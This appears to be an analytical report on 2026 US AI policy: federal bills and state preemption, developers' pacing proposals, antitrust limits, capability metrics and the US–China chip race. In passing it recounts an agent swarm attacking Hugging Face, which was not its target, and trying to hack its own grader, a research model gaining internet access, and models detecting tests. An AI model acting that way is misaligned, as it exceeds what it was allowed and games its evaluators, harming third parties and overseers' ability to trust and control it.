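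*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised its preemption clause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it displaced so much state law. That verdict is reasonable if states were likely to make developers do more than publish safety plans within three years, and less so otherwise.

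On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption was narrower, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office still expected the bill to turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal matters. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

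The November elections changed the bargain before that could happen. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also flipped six governorships and took full control of six more states (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Stricter state laws became more likely, and Democrats in Congress had less need to trade them away. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on by early December.

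### Three bills in December 2026

Two other proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
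|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government may block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet federal standards; Commerce Secretary may block release |
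| Stricter state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on liability, by holding developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company whose model broke into another firm's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, could owe that firm damages. Trahan put liability in a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Liability shifts costs towards the developers most likely to cause harm, whereas an audit costs a careful company about as much as a careless one.

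Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other duties would start only 18 months after signing, which would be September 2028 if the president signed the bill in March 2027. State laws would matter a great deal in the meantime. Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that New York's law will already be in force and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

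A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might move sooner. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will soon join his party's House leadership, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

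Lieu accepts preemption in principle, once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but says he would reject a federal ceiling. He has asked the industry whether it would rather have one federal rule or fifty state ones. If the federal law set only a floor, states could add stricter rules, and companies might have to follow both.

### The Senate talks

A separate negotiation began in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. It involved Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September senators seemed ready to introduce a bill within days, according to Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later Gold (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*) reported that they disagreed about how far it should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold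 (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) doubted that a bill would appear before the election.

The timing is consistent with a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. Democrats who expected to win the Senate could hope for better terms in January, so they had little to lose by waiting four months unless they thought a disaster was likely in that time. No participant has confirmed this motive, and the senators may simply have disagreed about the substance.

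Waiting has strengthened the Democrats' position, but they will still need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. In September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". In November Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Democrats are also divided over who should write the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, but WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) found other senior Democrats noncommittal. Lau and colleagues noted that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

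### How the developers' positions moved

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee for a federal agency that would license the most capable models. OpenAI argued openly for licensing at the time, according to CSIS. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047 and said such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

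OpenAI moved back towards binding rules in 2026. It published a blueprint for a federal framework under which outside assessors would examine frontier models and developers would have no blanket protection from liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint stated liability as a single principle and left others to write a workable standard. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The bill as introduced would have protected the company from new state duties, but the revised version would not. Continued support for the revised version would therefore be better evidence that OpenAI's view of regulation had changed.

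Anthropic's position was more consistent, though not always stricter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium in June 2025 as too blunt and objected to preempting state laws with nothing in exchange. He asked instead for a national transparency standard, which he said could later supersede state laws.

A year later, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block models that failed. He wrote that detailed laws might have missed the risks in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form they would take. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to find security flaws, had since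 made the risk of cyberattacks plain. The essay takes no position on preemption or liability, although Anthropic's 2024 proposal for SB 1047 had relied on holding developers responsible for catastrophes they actually caused.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the bill would have preempted the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Commerce Department would have needed a federal court order to block a model, and the court would have weighed the harm the order would do to the developer. Outside evaluators could have certified themselves. After strong criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption wording was imprecise and that the company would revise it.

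Anthropic's experience that summer helps explain the draft. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that in June the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw two models from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Without a federal law, Anthropic therefore faced sudden restrictions from the White House as well as state rules. A company in that position has reason to accept binding duties if they are subject to review by a judge. Hashim also reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government, but thinks it conceded too much, because the bill might have made dangerous models even harder to stop.

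### Market position, incidents or politics

Market position explains these reversals poorly. OpenAI was among the leading developers in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and it took a different view of federal approval each time. Companies with very different market positions also moved together. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia all signed a voluntary accord with Trump on outside and internal safety audits. Market position may help to explain which version of a rule each company prefers. If it does, companies should favour rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, and a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns that industry proposals could create "regulatory moats".

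Incidents explain the legislators' positions better than the companies'. The Kill Switch Act followed directly from the Hugging Face attack, and Jacobs cited models that hack other companies when she presented the SAFE AI Act. But Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, before anyone had disclosed that attack. The release of Mythos in April probably did influence him, though it was a demonstration of capability, not an accident. Incidents also cannot explain why companies asked for lighter rules in 2025, even though nothing had shown the technology to be safer.

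Political events best fit the timing of the shifts over binding rules. The turn against such rules came after Trump returned to office and repealed President Biden's order on AI oversight. The turn back toward them came after states passed new laws and the federal government first intervened against particular models. All three leading bills then dropped preemption of stricter state laws within about a month of the Democratic victory.

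This explanation is incomplete too, because Anthropic supported state laws in 2025 while the administration was attacking them. Politicians were also reacting to Mythos and the summer's incidents, so the causes are hard to separate. The most defensible reading is that politics determined which way most companies moved, and each company's own circumstances determined how far it went.

### Money in the 2026 elections

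Companies and investors also tried to influence which legislators were elected. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national framework instead of many state laws, started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that favours stronger safeguards. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own groups focused on state elections.

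The early results were mixed. In the Illinois primaries in March, Leading the Future's Democratic arm supported Melissa Bean, who won her party's nomination for a House seat, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his race. In North Carolina, a group funded by Anthropic's donation spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly defeated a challenger from the left.

Voters were unfriendly to the industry in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But the national swing to the Democrats had many causes, and it would have helped elect some candidates whom either group supported.

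A group's record of wins is weak evidence of its influence, because it can choose candidates who are likely to win anyway. If it backs 20 people who each have an 80% chance without its help, it can expect 16 victories even if its advertisements change no votes. A record of losses can understate its influence, because a legislator may quietly drop a bill for fear of a hostile campaign. The group then gets what it wanted without spending anything, so the result doesn't appear in any spending report. Spending totals also leave out direct lobbying, and some non-profit groups don't have to name their donors.

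A better test would compare the votes of similar legislators who did and did not receive help, but by early December Congress had held no floor vote on any of the three leading bills. Researchers may soon have more to study, because Hashim and colleagues expect AI companies to spend far more on the 2028 elections than they did in 2026.

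## The leading developers' 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of frontier AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work, but the developers had not agreed on a common limit. They could limit how they train models, when they release them or how they use them in research, and each choice would hurt some companies more than others.

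### From the Hugging Face attack to the first essay

The companies changed their tone after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading its performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

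OpenAI was the first to sacrifice some of its own work. Greg Brockman said that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that by 9 September OpenAI was itself asking for a slower race. Meanwhile, Anthropic was losing safety-minded staff. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, mentions two researchers who had just left, Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon, who both accused the industry of racing towards machines far more intelligent than people.

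Amodei's other reason for slowing down was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, eventually without human involvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, he explained, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learnt little from them about preventing either. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

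His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to what an employee has. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

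### The replies and the pauses

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the supporters, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing". These statements were easy to make. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk had not outlined any policy.

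Altman was more specific a few days later. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any large run of reinforcement learning. A safety case is an explicit argument that the work is safe, and reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Altman accepted that such precautions would make progress slower than it could be.

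President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state press was also hostile. Companies could still act alone, but Amodei's second and third steps both rely on governments. In September, Google and Meta signed Trump's voluntary accord on audits, the part of the programme that burdened them least.

OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company says the pause hurt its competitive position.

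Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of development, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up part of the delay. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and it stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

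Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer is three months ahead, a six-week delay loses it nearly half its lead over any rival that continues.

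### What each proposal would require

The companies' proposals became more precise in November. On the 22nd, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. On the 30th, Amodei published a second essay with principles for a federal law, and Altman and Brockman published their own statement a few hours later.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing in general. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Amodei also settles a question that Anthropic's draft bill had raised in October: he says a federal law should mainly be a floor, and obeying it should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier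 Essay*).

Embedded evaluators are meant to make it possible to check every other promise. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their salaries are a small expense for a frontier developer. The risk of leaked secrets is a larger burden, and it is greatest for a company that knows something its rivals do not.

Anthropic's first big test of the idea showed how the risk of helping competitors limits access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the removal. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators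 everything an employee would see.

Amodei wants Congress to set a speed limit that would bar companies from using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable for 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for any newly trained model that advances the frontier, with an exemption for safety work. Anthropic may sell the model during the wait, so the rule does not by itself delay customers' access.

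The wait limits how fast improvements can build on each other. If every model must wait 90 days before it helps build its successor, this can happen at most four times in a row in a year. A 60-day wait allows six and a 14-day wait allows 26. Training takes time too, so at today's pace Anthropic's own rule probably changes little. It would matter more if automation cut the time between models to a few weeks, which is the case Amodei has in mind.

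OpenAI's proposal sets no fixed period. Its first principle would limit how far AI exceeds human ability, and the limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Its second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability. For the first level, OpenAI wants the test to be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

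| Proposal | What it requires | Who would pay most |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Lasting access for outsiders, similar to an employee's | Companies with the most valuable secrets |
| Coordination among developers | Common standards and limits on unchecked progress | Whoever would otherwise move fastest; customers who wait for better models |
| Legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build successors | Companies whose research relies most on their newest model |
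| Anthropic's own rule | The same for 14 days, with safety work exempt | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Proof of safeguards before passing each capability level | The first company to reach a level |

### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that raises a competitor's costs can profit straight away, even if the competitor survives, whereas one that tries to ruin a competitor by selling below cost must first lose money itself.

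Suppose two companies, a leader and a follower, sell the same service at a price equal to 100 minus the total quantity they sell, and each spends 40 to supply a unit. If each chooses the most profitable quantity given the other's choice, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400. Now suppose a rule adds 3 to the leader's cost per unit and 12 to the follower's. The leader sells 22 units, the follower sells 13, and the price customers pay rises to 65. The leader's profit rises to 484, while the follower's falls to 169. If the rule had added 3 to both companies' unit costs, each would have earned 361. In this market, the leader gains whenever the rule adds more than twice as much to the follower's unit cost as to its own.

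Audits work differently because much of their cost is fixed. A $10 million audit costs a firm with $10 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, and a firm with $50 million in revenue 20%. The smaller firm may have to close. If half of its sales then go to the larger firm, which keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the larger firm gains $12.5 million a year, more than its own audit cost.

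A coverage threshold changes this result. With the $500 million threshold that California and New York use, the small firm pays nothing and the large one pays $10 million without displacing anyone. The smallest company covered would pay 2% of its revenue, which probably wouldn't put it out of business. A threshold doesn't help a large company that is still behind, such as one that spends heavily on training to try to reach the frontier.

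### A freeze for everyone or a delay for the leader

Suppose one developer is twelve weeks ahead of another. A rule that stops both for six weeks preserves that lead. If the rule stops only the leader and the follower continues at full speed, the lead falls to six weeks.

The follower may slow down too, because part of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If the follower in the example lost half its speed once the leader stopped, the lead would shrink to nine weeks instead of six.

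A longer wait before release may leave the real gap between the leader and its followers unchanged or even widen it, because the leader continues to improve its models in private while followers have fewer new ones to learn from. The leader loses sales, and companies that build products on its models also have to wait.

Anthropic's waiting period would impose a mild delay only on models that advance the frontier. A follower could use its newest model immediately until it caught up. OpenAI's limits would narrow the gap between developers. The first company to reach a limit would have to stop there until it demonstrated its safeguards, and if that took long enough, the others could catch up. The company that first solved the monitoring problem would gain the next advantage, which gives a developer with strong safety research a reason to favor the rule.

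These effects make it hard to explain both plans as leaders' attempts to hold back smaller firms, because each plan would bind a leader first. A leader could still benefit if it expected a richer rival to overtake it soon. Anthropic also has a stated reason to care about its rank. Amodei argues that good practices spread through competition for staff and customers, and that a company influences others more when it is in front. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list that includes an Anthropic comment, "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can accept a freeze on everyone much more easily than a long delay on itself.

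### Objections from outside the frontier

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's second essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argued that rules suited to companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the terms and then keep new competitors out. He also complained that Amodei, despite saying a great deal about controlling AI, had said nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

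The first part of this objection depends on what a start-up plans to build. Rules that cover only frontier developers would not apply to a video company, and may help it by slowing its suppliers' move into its market. They would be a barrier to a start-up that planned to train its own frontier model. The second part is harder to answer. An agency that could extend the waiting period would hold great power over companies whose fortunes depend on a few weeks, and it might treat them unequally. Court review and published criteria would reduce that danger but slow the agency in an emergency.

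The critics also include Cohere, Perplexity and the Institute of Foundation Models, which have different positions in the market. Cohere trains models for businesses and competes with much larger developers, so how much a rule would affect it depends on where the threshold is set. Perplexity, a search company, relies partly on other developers' models, so delays in releasing them would affect it. The Institute of Foundation Models, a university research organisation, publishes its models openly. It would have to pay any fixed cost from its research budget, whereas a commercial developer can recover such a cost from customers.

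The waiting period is harder on developers of open-weight models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can sell it to customers on the first day while forbidding its researchers to use it for 60 days. An open-weight developer cannot impose such a ban on people who download its model. If the rule applied to outside research too, the developer would have to delay the release by 60 days and would lose all of its early users. Legislators could exempt open models that are well behind the frontier without weakening the rule much. Exempting an open model at the frontier would defeat the rule's purpose, because every other developer could use the model to speed up its own work.

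*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection. It argues that the debate confuses using AI to help with AI research with handing control of the process to machines. Technologies have long helped to produce more of themselves, as iron tools help to make iron, and AI researchers have used AI in their work for years. The essay considers handing over control much more dangerous and supports laws against it, but warns that broad limits on AI-assisted research could hold back medicine and economic growth without making that handover less likely.

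Amodei's proposal falls between the two, since it permits AI-assisted research after a wait. Its value depends on whether 60 or 90 days is long enough for people to discover that a model should not help build the next one. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that much of the gain might come from the company's fast-growing spending on computing power, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell who is right.

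### Motive and effect

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei's second essay appeared eleven days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the company was advertising. Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its October share prospectus, which listed it among the risks to investors. The new models that would bring in money that quarter came out on 9 November, before the offering. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

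The same critic accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has also made larger sacrifices when it had no share sale to promote. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei estimated that this used up a significant part of a several-month lead. He has pointed out that people can suggest a hidden motive for any of the company's decisions. thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that several of the decisions were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

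A legislator can judge a company's proposed rule by how much danger it removes, which companies it burdens, and whether an outsider can check that they obey it. This doesn't require knowing the company's motive, which nobody outside it can establish. DuPont expected to profit from the ozone treaty, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. A sincere founder could also propose a rule that unintentionally ruins smaller competitors.

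Anthropic's voluntary measures do worst on the last of these. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. These are reasons to want a law with independent checks, whether or not the company is sincere.

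### What competition law allows

Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. They were mostly talking about different things. A company can admit auditors, write safety cases or delay its own training without anyone's permission, but competitors who promise each other to train more slowly are agreeing to limit what they produce, which is the kind of conduct American courts treat most severely.

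The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety is a weak defence for such agreements. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a professional rule against competitive bidding by arguing that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts could give the same answer to developers who argued that a race would produce dangerous AI. Developers are generally free to lobby together for a law, however, so they have a legal reason to prefer a statute to a private pact.

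Pachocki's plan tries to find a middle ground between independent action and agreement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as one in which each developer would individually adopt the common limits. Companies may lawfully behave alike if each decides alone. But if they publish sensitive figures and urge each other to accept the same ceiling, a court may find that they have an understanding, even if they signed nothing.

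Consumers have already brought an antitrust suit. Pacing lowers the risk for buyers, as it does for everyone else, but they also pay higher prices or wait longer for better models. In the two-company example above, customers paid 65 instead of 60. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has also criticized the developers' proposals.

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption. Its terms would determine who benefits. If it covered only talks about testing methods and incidents, small companies would have little to fear, but the developers still could not agree on how fast to proceed. If it also covered training schedules and release dates, the developers could slow down together, but they would also learn enough about each other's plans to compete less in other ways. Companies outside the talks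 would face standards written by their largest rivals. Requiring an official to approve and publish each agreement could limit abuse, but an administration opposed to any slowdown could refuse to approve one.

### The choice of yardstick

A shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI proposes perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. Let pᵢ be the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next in position i of a test text with N tokens. Its log-perplexity, also known as its loss, is

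L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e to the power L. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A lower figure means better predictions.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published log-perplexity scores for the company's models, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants developers to agree on a limit that they won't cross until they have, for example, a better way to monitor models' reasoning. One advantage he sees in the measure is that it remains informative as ordinary tests become too easy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*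 notes that he didn't set a first limit or a date.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve and several objections. His main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, while reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

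| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Under OpenAI's proposal, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all progress in that period came from other methods. A limit on loss alone would therefore burden companies that improve by building better base models and spare those that rely on reinforcement learning.

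It would also give companies a reason to change their methods. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated alignment tests, where lower scores are better, its larger recent models did better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These results are weak evidence, because more capable models are also better at noticing when they are being tested.

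The choice of test text creates another dispute. OpenAI scored its models on its own internal code. A developer that trains mostly on code would do well on such a text and reach the limit sooner than one that trains on more conversation or scientific writing. A ceiling would also give companies a reason to want bad scores. A developer could remove material resembling the test from its training data to make its model appear less capable than it was. Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare across companies, and Microsoft's AI chief has made the same point. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether rivals and open-weight developers would accept such a cap.

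Anthropic prefers a mixture of measures. Kaplan's list includes the capability of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors and a delay before internal use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

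Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to favour measures on which they do not look harmless. Anthropic relies heavily on AI in its own research, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its systems, so a limit on automated research would bind it early. OpenAI revealed competitively sensitive figures to promote a measure on which its recent models had advanced quickly. Each company may simply trust the numbers it has used for years. But using its own measure also gives a company an advantage, because it needs no new tests and already knows how it scores.

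American state laws already use computing power as a measure, but it has become less reliable. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, many of them far below it. Under such a rule, a company that finds ways to train with less computing power is regulated more lightly, while a less efficient rival can be covered even though its model is weaker.

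Several measures together would be harder to game and would spread the burden, since a company that passed one easily might struggle with another. They would also give the developers more terms to bargain over, starting with how to combine the scores, because a company close to the limit on one measure would want that measure to count for less.

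## The United States and China: chips, talks and the question of who is ahead

In his September essay, Dario Amodei warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. That lead depends heavily on advanced chips, and the American government can block their sale to China. The government can withhold the chips to protect the lead, allow sales for money, or offer them in exchange for a safety agreement, but it cannot do all of these with the same chips.

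### What each government has and wants

American developers have better models and far more computing power. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual survey of AI counted 50 leading models from the United States and 30 from China, and put American private investment at $285.9 billion.

China is stronger in electricity. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about ten times as much as the United States. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that electricity does not make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory, and that this shortage would stop China from using an American slowdown to take a decisive lead. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat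 as models may fall behind*, Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, will do about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision operations per second as Nvidia's Rubin.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Ahead, and wants to stay there | Behind, and does not want a rule that keeps it there |
| Computing power | Many advanced chips, but limited electricity | Plenty of electricity, but few advanced chips |
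| Chip supply | Home of Nvidia; wants control over exports but also income from them | Wants foreign chips now and its own chips later |
| Open-weight models | Its best models are closed; fears misuse and copying | Makes the best open models and offers them to other countries |
| Markets | Wants the world to build on American chips and models | Wants customers for cheap models and an end to technology restrictions |

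### How large the lead is

Most estimates of the gap in months measure how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index and finds an average gap of seven months since 2023. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own tests to put DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model previewed in April 2026, about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that Chinese model, released in June, with American models from the previous December and February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examined GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on hacking alone.

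Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reached a very different conclusion, that the gap between the two countries' top models "has closed almost completely". The best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

| Estimate | Method | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many tests, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
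| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 | Nine tests in five fields, two of them kept from developers | About 8 months |
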